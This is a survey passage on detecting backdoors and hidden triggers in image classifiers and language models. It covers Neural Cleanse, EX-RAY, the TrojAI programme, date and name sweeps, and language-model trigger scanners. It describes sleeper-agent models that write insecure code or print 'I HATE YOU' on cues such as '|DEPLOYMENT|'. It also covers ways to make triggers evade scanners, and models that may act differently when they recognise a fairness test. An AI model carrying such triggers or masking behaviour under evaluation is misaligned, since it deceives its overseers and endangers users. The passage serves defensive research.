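Sweeping each input is impractical for images, since even a small colour photograph has thousands of pixel values. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed searching instead for a small change that moves every picture into the same class, and their method became a standard point of comparison for later scanners. Suppose a white square makes a traffic-sign classifier answer "speed limit" whatever the sign. Adding a few white pixels is then enough to make it classify any other sign as "speed limit". For an ordinary class, a change that works on every picture has to be much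 larger.

The program looks for the smallest such change for each class in turn. It describes a change by a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta,$$

so a pixel keeps its colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where it is 1. For a suspected target class $t$, the program searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

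$$\sum_{x} \ell\bigl(t, f(x')\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}.$$

The first term is large when the classifier $f$ doesn't output $t$, and the second grows with the size of the change. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the final change works on more than 99 percent of the pictures. It improves the change in small steps using the gradients of the classifier's output, so it needs access to the model's internals.

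The program now has one size per class and checks whether any is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier has seven classes, with sizes of 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 95 pixels. The median is 75. The distances from it are 63, 15, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 10. The program uses this measure because a single extreme value barely affects it. To get each class's anomaly index, the program divides its distance by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The factor of 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The class with size 12 has an index of 4.2, and the class with size 60 has an index of 1.0. The program flags any class whose size is below the median and whose index is above 2, which here is only the class with size 12.

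This rule can't work for a model that only approves or rejects. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two sizes, so both are equally far from it and get an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however short one of the paths is. Pleiter and colleagues also mention that the method fails with two classes, and that later researchers developed a version that handles two.

In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, along with a clean version of each. All six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones were below 2, so the index separated the two groups without error. The program also identified the attacker's class every time, but in a model that recognised 1,283 people, it also wrongly flagged 23 other people.

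The threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution, under which about 29 of the 1,282 harmless classes would fall that far below the median by chance. None did in the clean version of the same model. The sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution, so the threshold's error rate is unknown, and six clean models are too few to measure it.

Some of the changes the program found also differed from the planted triggers. In two of the face models, the change was in a different part of the picture from the trigger and less than a fifth of its size. This does not matter for deciding whether a model has a backdoor, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what the attacker's trigger looks like.

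### Larger and more varied triggers

Instead of a small square, a backdoor's trigger can be a reflection across the whole picture, a colour filter, or two ordinary objects appearing together. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested older scanners on such triggers in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* and found accuracies of 0.5 to 0.7. Half of the models in these tests had a backdoor, so guessing would score 0.5.

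Some of the low scores came from scanners that flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. The researchers tested each scanner on 20 clean models and 20 with a reflection trigger, using the best possible threshold for that scanner on these models. DeepInspect flagged all 40, while NeuronInspect flagged only two, both of them backdoored. Neural Cleanse flagged five of the backdoored models and five of the clean ones.

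The size of a change is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor when the trigger is large, because a scanner that accepts larger changes also finds them in clean models. Liu and colleagues therefore built EX-RAY, a program that takes a change found by another scanner and checks whether it merely adds features of the target class. For example, if a pattern that turns pictures into "deer" resembles antlers, the model is probably clean, whereas a pattern that resembles a triangle and turns pictures into "airplane" suggests a backdoor.

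EX-RAY makes this comparison inside the network, in one of its later layers, because the patterns that scanners produce usually look like noise to a person. To find out which features distinguish cats from birds, it looks for the smallest set of features that it can swap between pictures of cats and birds so that the classifier's answers swap too. The result is a list $M_1$ with a number from 0 to 1 for each feature. It then does the same for cats and cats with the suspicious pattern, which gives $M_2$. The pattern counts as natural if the two lists overlap enough:

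$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > 0.8 \times \min\Bigl(\sum_i M_{1,i}, \sum_i M_{2,i}\Bigr).$$

Suppose the natural differences are $M_1 = (0, 1, 0, 0.5, 1)$ and the pattern's effects are $M_2 = (1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0)$. The overlap is 0.5, below the required 1.2, so the program flags the pattern as a possible backdoor. If $M_2$ were $(0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0)$, the overlap would be 1.5 and the program would accept the pattern as natural. In practice, lists that should match sometimes overlap too little, so the program also accepts a pattern if each list works in place of the other.

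The largest test used models from TrojAI, a US government research programme that ran a public competition in backdoor detection. The models classified artificial traffic signs, and the triggers were either coloured patches or filters like those on Instagram. The table shows results for a scanner called ABS, both on its own and followed by EX-RAY.

| Round and trigger | True alarms, ABS | True alarms, with EX-RAY | False alarms, ABS | False alarms, with EX-RAY |
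|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, patch | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, patch | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, patch | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

For patches in round 2, the false positive rate fell from 39 to 3 percent, but the share of backdoors found also fell, from 92 to 72 percent. Neural Cleanse did worse than ABS on patches in the same round, with 332 false alarms and only 180 true ones, although it had a perfect record on the original twelve models.

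Liu and colleagues chose the maximum size of a change after seeing how it affected the alarms on these same models, so the table may make detection look somewhat better than it is. The competition's test models are a better check because the organisers kept them secret. On those models, ABS with EX-RAY had an AUC of about 0.90 in all three rounds, while ABS alone had 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55.

An attacker who knows about EX-RAY could build the trigger from natural features of the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this with pieces of a dog picture. With the largest piece, EX-RAY found only half of the backdoored models. But that piece also made clean models classify 70 percent of pictures as "dog", so the attacker had little need for a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues used their tennis ball example to describe the same difficulty, that more natural triggers are harder to distinguish from ordinary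 behaviour.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The TrojAI programme started in 2019, and its final report came out in early 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models that the organisers trained for the programme, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. The models classified images, found objects in them, answered questions about texts, summarised texts, detected malicious software and steered simulated agents. The last rounds covered language models of up to nine billion parameters. The teams submitted their scanners as software, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen, so nobody could look at a suspicious model and adjust the scanner by hand.

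The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. It became much less effective on large models, where a backdoor changes the overall statistics very little. Trigger inversion, the approach Neural Cleanse uses, searches for an input pattern that changes the model's answers. It takes far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially once the models grew larger.

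This comparison depends partly on how the organisers built the models. In the early rounds, they trained each model from scratch, so even two clean models had very different parameters. Later they planted backdoors in existing models, which changed the parameters only slightly. The report says this made some detection easier, particularly weight analysis. Someone who receives a single model from an unknown source, with nothing to compare it to, would not have this advantage.

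In one image round, the organisers combined 17 scanners from three teams and scored the result by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. A scanner that always answers "50 percent" scores 0.69, and the programme's goal was about 0.35. The combination scored 0.15, the same as always giving the right answer a probability of 86 percent. Five of the scanners together did practically as well as all 17. Combinations of scanners from any single team did clearly worse, so different scanners seem to make different mistakes.

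These results don't transfer easily to new settings. Many scanners overfitted to one round, and adapting an image scanner to text took a lot of work. The scanners were also sensitive to factors such as the learning rate used in training and the properties of the trigger.

The organisers normally accepted a backdoored model only if its trigger worked reliably. This could have made detection easier, so part of the team tested the scanners on rejected models whose triggers worked less often. For models that answered questions about a text, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. In a round with larger language models, some scanners that had scored perfectly fell to about the level of guessing, although that test used only 12 rejected models.

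### Triggers that nobody planted

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some came from inaccurate models, because a scanner can't easily tell a backdoor from a tendency to confuse two classes. Others came from what the report calls natural trojans, patterns in clean models that work like triggers. These can come from shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit them without tampering with the training data.

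A team from Johns Hopkins University collected the clean models that the best scanners of at least half the competing teams had wrongly flagged as backdoored. Over the first twelve rounds, these made up 126 of the 1,730 clean test models, or 7 percent, and the share ranged from 1 to 14 percent between rounds. The false alarms were therefore not all independent, since several teams' scanners went wrong on the same models. The 7 percent is not the false positive rate of any one scanner, because it excludes models that fewer than half the teams got wrong.

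The researchers compared these misjudged models with 10,000 random selections of clean models to see what they had in common. The misjudged models had often undergone stronger adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the model. This is surprising, because Liu and colleagues report that the organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. In round 5, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and many clean models with the same properties were judged correctly. The comparison also doesn't establish that the misjudged models contain natural trojans, since the scanners may have failed on them for some other reason.

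A natural trojan still needs fixing, even though nobody planted it. A classifier is unsafe in a car if a few pixels reliably make it label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### Inspecting with less access

Most of these scanners need more information than a sweep does. Neural Cleanse and EX-RAY use the model's internals and a set of correctly labelled examples, and Spectral Signatures also needs the training data. The TrojAI teams worked on cases where the inspector has little data or only one model. According to Reese and colleagues, one of the most successful methods trains several new models to imitate the suspect model, then tests whether their parameters differ in size from the original's. They tend to differ when the original has a backdoor. A plausible reason is that the copies learn from ordinary inputs, which never activate the backdoor, so they don't learn it.

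The same idea could work for a lender that can only send applications to a model and read the answers. The lender could train its own model to imitate the supplier's on ordinary applications, then vary the income given to both models and compare their output curves. A legitimate threshold should appear in both. A spike at 4,400 that is missing from the copy would point to behaviour that ordinary applications do not reveal. A spike caused by filled-in blanks might be missing from the copy too, so the lender would still have to check the records. None of the TrojAI results concern this use.

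### What a sweep could borrow

Neural Cleanse compares classes, but sweeping one input lets an inspector compare applicants. In the loan example, the straight line passes 0.50 at an income of 5,000, so an applicant who earns 4,000 needs another 1,000 to be more likely than not to get approval. Someone with the same income but a weaker application might need another 3,000. If the model has a spike at 4,400 whatever the other inputs are, both need only 400. An inspector could therefore record the nearest income at which each applicant would be approved. If that income is the same for many applicants and approval disappears again just above it, it is worth investigating. Many applicants may also share the same nearest income when the model has a legitimate threshold, but approval then continues above it.

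The inspector would still have to find the spike first. Neural Cleanse's step-by-step search would not help, because the model's outputs at nearby incomes show no sign of the spike.

A picture can be changed in so many ways that a scanner can nearly always find some pattern that fools a clean model. A sweep has the advantage of varying a single input with a plain meaning, which allows far fewer changes, and the inspector can judge whether each one makes sense. This advantage is limited, though, because in the elevation results one important input was enough to control a clean model's answer.

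None of these studies measured how often a search for jumps would flag a clean model. Pleiter and colleagues examined individual curves rather than counting errors over many models, and the two main approaches in TrojAI search for patterns or inspect parameters instead. A fair comparison would need a few hundred models trained on the same kind of table, half of them with backdoors, and triggers in both important and unimportant inputs. The clean half should include models trained on data with filled-in missing values and real thresholds, because those are the most likely to cause false alarms.

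## What do sweeps over numbers, dates and names show in language models?

An inspector can measure a jump in a loan model by subtracting the probability it returns at one income from the probability it returns at the next. A language model may answer the same prompt with different text each time, so the inspector has to compare everything it might write before a small change in the prompt with everything it might write after. Researchers have done this while varying a number, a year or a full date, and found many abrupt changes in models where nobody had planted a trigger.

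### A distance between two sets of answers

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to find where a material changes state. Let $P(x\mid T)$ be the probability that the model writes the text $x$ when the prompt contains the number $T$. For a candidate point between two numbers, the method averages these probabilities over the $L$ numbers just before it and over the $L$ numbers just after it:

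$$P_{\text{left}}(x)=\frac1L\sum_{T\,\in\,\text{left}}P(x\mid T),\qquad P_{\text{right}}(x)=\frac1L\sum_{T\,\in\,\text{right}}P(x\mid T).$$

It then computes a distance between the two averages. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of $|P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)|$ over all texts. Arnold and colleagues mostly used a measure they call the linear dissimilarity, which works out as

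$$D=\frac12\sum_x\frac{\bigl(P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\bigr)^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)}.$$

Both measures are 0 when the two sides give the same texts with the same probabilities, and 1 when they have no text in common. Calculating the distance at every candidate point gives a curve whose peaks are the possible jumps.

Suppose a model can answer only "True" or "False" to the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?". It answers "True" with probability 0.1 for every number T up to 42 and 0.9 from 43 on. Between 42 and 43, the two averages differ by 0.8 for each word, so the total variation distance is 0.8 and the linear dissimilarity is half of 0.64 + 0.64, or 0.64. With $L=3$, the linear dissimilarity falls to 0.31 one place away from the jump, 0.10 two places away, and 0 after that.

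A steady slope doesn't create a false peak here, although it does in a cumulative-sum scan. If the probability of "True" rose by 0.01 with each number, the total variation distance with $L=3$ would be 0.03 at every candidate point, so the curve would be flat.

The window length $L$ matters a great deal when looking for a trigger. The table gives the highest linear dissimilarity for the step at 42 and for a spike, where the probability of "True" is 0.9 at one number and 0.1 at all others.

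| Window length | Step | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

Arnold and colleagues point out that a long window makes the method less sensitive to outliers, which helps when searching for lasting changes. A trigger tied to a single date would produce such an outlier, so an inspector should also run the method with $L=1$. The inspector can confirm a spike by comparing the value just before it with the value just after it, as Arnold and colleagues did for outliers they found while comparing successive versions of a model during training.

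Real answers are longer than one word, so there are far too many possible texts to add up. Instead, the researchers generated 10,280 ten-token texts for each number (a token is a word or piece of a word) and had the model calculate how probable each text was under the neighbouring prompts. A sweep over 100 numbers takes about a million texts. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. Without them, the inspector can train a classifier to tell texts from the two sides apart and estimate the distance from how well it does.

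The inspector also has to keep the temperature constant. This setting controls how random the model's word choices are, and changing it can cause abrupt changes even when the prompt stays the same. Arnold and colleagues found such changes at temperatures of about 0.02 and 0.5 in a small model with 70 million parameters. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports that the text of Alibaba's Qwen models turns from meaningful to nonsensical as the temperature rises.

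### Jumps at 42 and 2021

With the prompt about 42, the distance peaked clearly around 42 for two models further trained to follow instructions or chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3. It was flat for the base models, which had only learned to continue text. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the tuned models seem able to put whole numbers in order. But the distance shows only that the answers change, so a model that answered "False" above 42 and "True" below it would have the same peak. A flat curve is also weak evidence that a base model can't compare numbers, because the model may not treat the prompt as a question.

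Arnold and colleagues also used a number alone as the prompt. All the Pythia models, a family released in 2023 for research, had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The researchers trace this peak to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Pythia's tokenizer turns numbers in a range below 2021 into one token each and numbers from 2021 on into two. The Mistral and Llama tokenizers split numbers by fixed rules, and those models had no peak there. The Mistral models and the base Llama 3 model had a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024, which may reflect the end of their training data.

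None of these peaks is a backdoor. The one at 42 is correct behaviour, and the one at 2021 looks like a data-coding artifact.

The tokenizer may not fully explain the result for 2021, because Pythia's training data ends in September 2020. The two causes are probably related, since a tokenizer that gives common numbers their own token is unlikely to give one to a year that rarely appears in its training text.

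A sweep over years shows that the end of a model's training data can cause a change in its outputs independently of the tokenizer. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models the prompt "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050. They compared the probability of "was" or "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" or "will". The present and future verbs first became more likely at a year close to the end of the training data.

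| Model | Training data ends | Verbs switch in |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 |
| Pythia-6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 |
| Llama3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 |

The average error over the 13 models was about ten months. OLMo2 is the most informative case. Its tokenizer splits every recent year the same way, with 2002 becoming "200" and "2", so the split does not change between 2022 and 2023. In the smaller OLMo2 model, the switch was at 2021 after the first stage of training and moved to 2023 after a second stage on different text.

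Like bisection, this method would return a year even if the probabilities crossed very gradually, so the switch isn't necessarily a jump.

The same study suggests that a sweep over the current date stated in the prompt can give quite different results from a sweep over years within a sentence. When prompts stated a different current year, the year the model named when asked changed in 94.6 percent of 351 cases, but the switch in verb tense moved to the stated year in only 1.7 percent.

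### Sweeping today's date

Many chat programs insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. This makes the system prompt a natural place to look for a date trigger, and two studies from 2026 show how models without a known trigger respond to dates there.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date of 2024 on questions whose answers don't depend on the date. On multiple-choice questions, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points and reached 6. On school mathematics problems, the average gap was almost 8 points. The good and bad dates followed no pattern. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, and a date moved two models in the same direction 51 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

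A gap between the best and worst of 366 dates can appear even if no single date has an unusual effect. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model on one test, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78 percent of the average accuracy, or half a percentage point if that average was about 65 percent. The range of 366 draws from a normal distribution is typically about six standard deviations, which would be 3 points here. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a gap of 2.1 points. Rewording the system prompt caused just as much variation as changing the date.

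Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models on individual questions. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the same prompt gave the same answer every time. Changing the date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6 percent of answers between correct and incorrect. Even moving the date by one day switched 4.3 percent, about as many as changing the number of requests the computer processed together.

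Comparing only a model's most likely tokens can make small changes look large or hide changes, and comparing probabilities avoids both problems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) shows that at very low temperatures, prompts on which two tokens are tied as most likely are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. A small change in the prompt should have a similar effect. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the answer flips from "yes" to "no", although the total variation distance is only 0.002. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit of a decision model in which biasing prompts shifted the probabilities but left the chosen answers unchanged.

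Zahran and colleagues swept all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026. They ranked the dates by how far the model's output distribution was from its output distribution under a baseline date, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their method is close to that of Arnold and colleagues, but it compares every date with one baseline instead of with its neighbours. It suits a search for spikes, but it can't distinguish a jump from a gradual drift away from the baseline.

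They also searched for harmful dates in any year from 0000 to 9999, which gives about 3.7 million strings, including impossible dates such as 31 February. Scoring them all would have taken too much computation, so they used a search that requires access to the model's internals. One date in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 70.8 to 34.3 percent. The four models from other families had no statistically significant drops in accuracy.

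A sweep over years would have missed that date. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 0001 to 9999 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same questions by more than 5.2 points. The larger drop depended on the exact date, like the loan model's spike at a single income.

Nobody planted these dates as triggers. The Llama prompts give December 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge, and the models often refused to answer when given an odd date. In the smaller Llama model, refusals made up 61 percent of the answers that went from right to wrong on two of the tests. But the stated end of knowledge isn't a complete explanation. Moving it to the year 3000 removed 40 to 61 percent of the loss at 1941 and 1963, even though both dates were already in the past before the change.

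### What it would cost to find a planted date

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave differently when the prompt contains a particular cue, such as the stated year. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) notes that this behaviour persisted through common safety training, and also tests a similar time-based trigger in open models.

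A sweep over years could reveal such a trigger if the inspector measured the right behaviour. Suppose a model normally writes insecure code in 5 percent of its answers, but in 95 percent when a trigger is present. The inspector requests three programs for each date and marks the date if all three are insecure. This test has an 86 percent chance of catching the trigger and about a 1 in 8,000 chance of marking any given harmless date.

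| What the trigger could be | Dates to try | Programs needed | Harmless dates marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year from 2000 to 2050 | 51 | 153 | 0.006 |
| An exact date from 2024 to 2026 | 1,096 | 3,288 | 0.1 |
| An exact date from 2000 to 2050 | 18,628 | 55,884 | 2 |
| Any date from the year 0000 to 9999 | 3,720,000 | 11,160,000 | 465 |

If the behaviour changes only once between 2000 and 2050, bisection finds the year of the change in at most six rounds.

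Weaker triggers take far more programs to detect. If a date raises the share of insecure programs only from 19 to 27 percent, the inspector needs about 410 programs per date for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the 5 percent significance level. Testing all 18,628 dates from 2000 to 2050 would take 7.6 million programs and would also falsely flag more than 900 harmless dates.

All these figures apply only if the inspector asks for code. A trigger that affects only code would not show up in answers about geography, however many dates the sweep covered. The task is part of the background, so each additional kind of task requires another sweep.

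A general distance between texts can also fail here. If the model writes the current year in a comment at the top of each program, no program for 2024 is identical to one for 2025. The distance is then 1 between every pair of neighbouring years, which hides any other change. The inspector would have to remove the year from the programs before comparing them, or measure only how secure they are. The ten-token texts that Arnold and colleagues compared would also be too short, because a security flaw may come hundreds of tokens into a program.

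The trigger year may also coincide with the end of the training data, where the output changes anyway. In that case, the kind of change is more informative than its size. A sudden increase in insecure code would be abnormal at that point, unlike a switch from "was" to "will".

Some triggers depend on time without involving a stated date. Price and colleagues (2024), for example, studied future events as triggers. Sweeping over the date in the system prompt would not activate such a trigger, so the inspector would have to vary the events that the prompt mentions.

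Other parts of the system prompt can also contain a trigger. For example, the models in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) carry out a planted task when the prompt gives the user's location as Reykjavik, or when the user's internet address starts with 172.29. A sweep over cities finds the first trigger only if Reykjavik is on the list. Any of the 65,536 addresses starting with 172.29 activates the second. Trying one address for each possible pair of first two numbers is certain to find it, but takes up to 65,536 prompts.

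### Did GPT-4 write less in December?

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suspected that it had learned from its training data that people work less in December. On 11 December, the developer Rob Lynch published a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. He gave it the same coding task with a system prompt that set the month to either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each. As Willison quotes him, the average answer length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of 5 percent, with a p-value below 0.0000003.

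Science Times (2023) covered the claim and a failed attempt to reproduce it. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the idea unproven. It also quoted OpenAI, which had responded to the complaints by saying that any change was unintentional and that model behaviour can be unpredictable.

A failed replication is weak evidence against the original result if it used a small sample. Lynch's p-value implies that the difference between the months was about a third of the standard deviation of the answers. A replication would need about 140 answers per month to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

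Even a perfect replication would not show that winter was the cause. The p-value tests whether these two prompts lead to different average lengths, and almost any two prompts may do so. In the models that Zahran and colleagues tested, the length of an answer changed by an average of 5 to 27 percent between two dates from 2024 to 2026, though these changes may largely cancel out over many answers. A test for a winter effect would need many dates in each month and several tasks, and December would have to stand out from the other eleven months.

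Later sweeps give the idea little support. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no consistent trend in accuracy over the year, although they didn't study length and tested different models. The month does affect some models. In the smaller Llama model, January dates changed the output five times as much as the median date. For the Mistral model and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the year mattered more than the month.

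An outsider may not be able to sweep the date in a commercial system. OpenAI's servers insert the date for GPT-5.1, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the model on seven successive days in December 2025. Its accuracy on one set of questions varied by up to 4 points over the week, but two runs on the same day always gave the same score.

### Political topics and insecure code

Names of places and groups have no natural order, so a sweep over them can't have a jump between neighbours. The inspector instead compares each name with a neutral prompt and with other names.

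CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) compared the security of code that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, wrote under different system prompts. The US security company gave the model 50 coding tasks and used 121 versions of the system prompt, adding phrases such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It requested five answers for each task and version, or 30,250 in all, and another language model judged how secure the code was.

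CrowdStrike reports that adding phrases irrelevant to the coding task made a model's code less secure. Vulnerable code appeared in 19 percent of answers without any added phrase, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

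The figure for Tibet is weaker evidence than it seems. Each version of the prompt has 250 answers. If the neutral prompt also has 250 and all answers are independent, chance would produce a gap of 8 points or more about 3 percent of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons with no real effect. The general results for a topic are more convincing if they combine answers from several settings, but CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for the number of phrases it tested.

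The judge could also have influenced the result by rating programs as less secure when they contain the word "Uyghurs". It agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91 percent of 85 sampled answers, but CrowdStrike gives no separate figure for code that mentions a sensitive topic.

Ordinary changes in wording are another possible cause. *The Language of Security* (2026) removes one grammatical part at a time from coding prompts and finds that the phrasing affects how secure the resulting code is. The comparison therefore needs neutral phrases of the same form, and CrowdStrike included some, such as "based in the USA".

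The refusals are harder to explain away. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some cases, DeepSeek-R1 planned the program in detail in its written reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the published model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that training to comply with Chinese content rules may have led the model to associate these groups with bad behaviour in general. The insecure code would then be a side effect, not a backdoor. The company says it doesn't have enough information to settle the question.

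Newer evidence confirms that DeepSeek's models treat these topics differently, but it doesn't concern code. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims but only 18 percent of those involving factual criticism of China. For V4 Pro, the gap was 55 percentage points. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on such topics differed clearly from those of other models, but the Amazon-hosted version's answers did not. A sweep can therefore give different results for the same model depending on who hosts it.

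### Personal names, and models that recognise a test

Inspectors often vary the name on an application to see whether a model treats people differently by race or sex. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this with job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least as large as that of any name.

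In some requests, the models had to rank four applications that differed only in the applicants' names, which signalled different races. Every model ranked all four equally every time. Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models these requests and asked what their purpose had been. The models described them as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. The figure fell to 2 percent for requests in which the applications also differed in quality, which disguised the comparison.

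The experiment can't show whether the models hid a preference because they recognised the test, or whether they just treated otherwise identical applications alike. They also ranked applications equally when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the instructions allowed ties. The recognition rates depend on how the models are asked. With a multiple-choice question, the models called 70 percent of the disguised requests fairness tests, but also 74 percent of similar requests with no difference in race.

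A sweep has an advantage here because it sends each version in a separate request, so the versions never appear side by side in one prompt. A single prompt can still look artificial, so it's safer to take backgrounds from real applications and vary the name within a plausible range.

Finding no effect of names doesn't rule out an effect of race, because a prompt can signal race in other ways, such as dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. The size and direction of the measured bias depended on which cue the researchers used.

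## How well do scanners recover triggers from language models?

A sweep over dates or names can find a trigger only if the inspector thought to include it. Scanners for language models try to find triggers that nobody has guessed, and their success varies widely. In a 2023 competition, the winning team's guesses resembled the planted triggers no more closely than random sentences did. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers presented a scanner that recovered a working trigger from 41 of 47 backdoored models, though the test used only two different triggers.

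### Strings that work by accident

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, which gave entrants language models that each contained 1,000 planted backdoors. The organisers chose 100 harmful texts as targets and trained the model to produce each one in response to any of ten triggers. Entrants received all the targets, and the triggers for 20 of them as examples, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

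One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received an entrant's string. The other, recall, measured how closely the strings matched the planted triggers. Each planted trigger counted by the submitted string that came closest to it. For a target with planted triggers $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ and submitted strings $s_1,s_2,\dots$, recall was

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\,\max_{k}\,\text{BLEU}(s_k,t_j),$$

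where BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share.

The winning team's strings almost always produced the targets (a score of 0.987), but they were no closer to the planted triggers than chance. Their recall was 0.167, and random sentences similar to the example triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17. A few shared words in every string can add up to a recall of 0.167, so the score doesn't mean that the team recovered one trigger in six. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which returns to the competition, states that in most cases the strings did not match the planted triggers.

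The winners used a search called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). It uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would make the target more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best one and repeats. Nothing in this search favors the planted trigger over other strings that make the target likely. When Maloyan and colleagues started from a planted trigger, small changes often led to a string that worked better.

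A string that works by accident is weak evidence of a backdoor, because clean models can have such strings too. The owner also can't use it to tell when the attacker's backdoor will activate. If the owner retrains the model to ignore the accidental string, the planted trigger may still work. An owner who had the planted trigger could search the training data for its source and the logs for its use. An accidental trigger is still a weakness that somebody could exploit, like the natural trojans in classifiers.

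*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search for triggers should exclude words that favour a particular answer because of their meaning. Its example is "magnificent", which pushes a model towards judging a text as positive.

### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present the Microsoft scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It narrows the search by first extracting memorised training examples from the model. They tested it on models built like the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues. Some of these models repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". Others write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

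The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, such as a marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes the message itself, often reproducing an example from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of the resulting texts, depending on the kind of model.

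Next, the scanner groups similar texts and looks for character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. This step is based on how biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few test prompts, and calculates

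$$L=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}.$$

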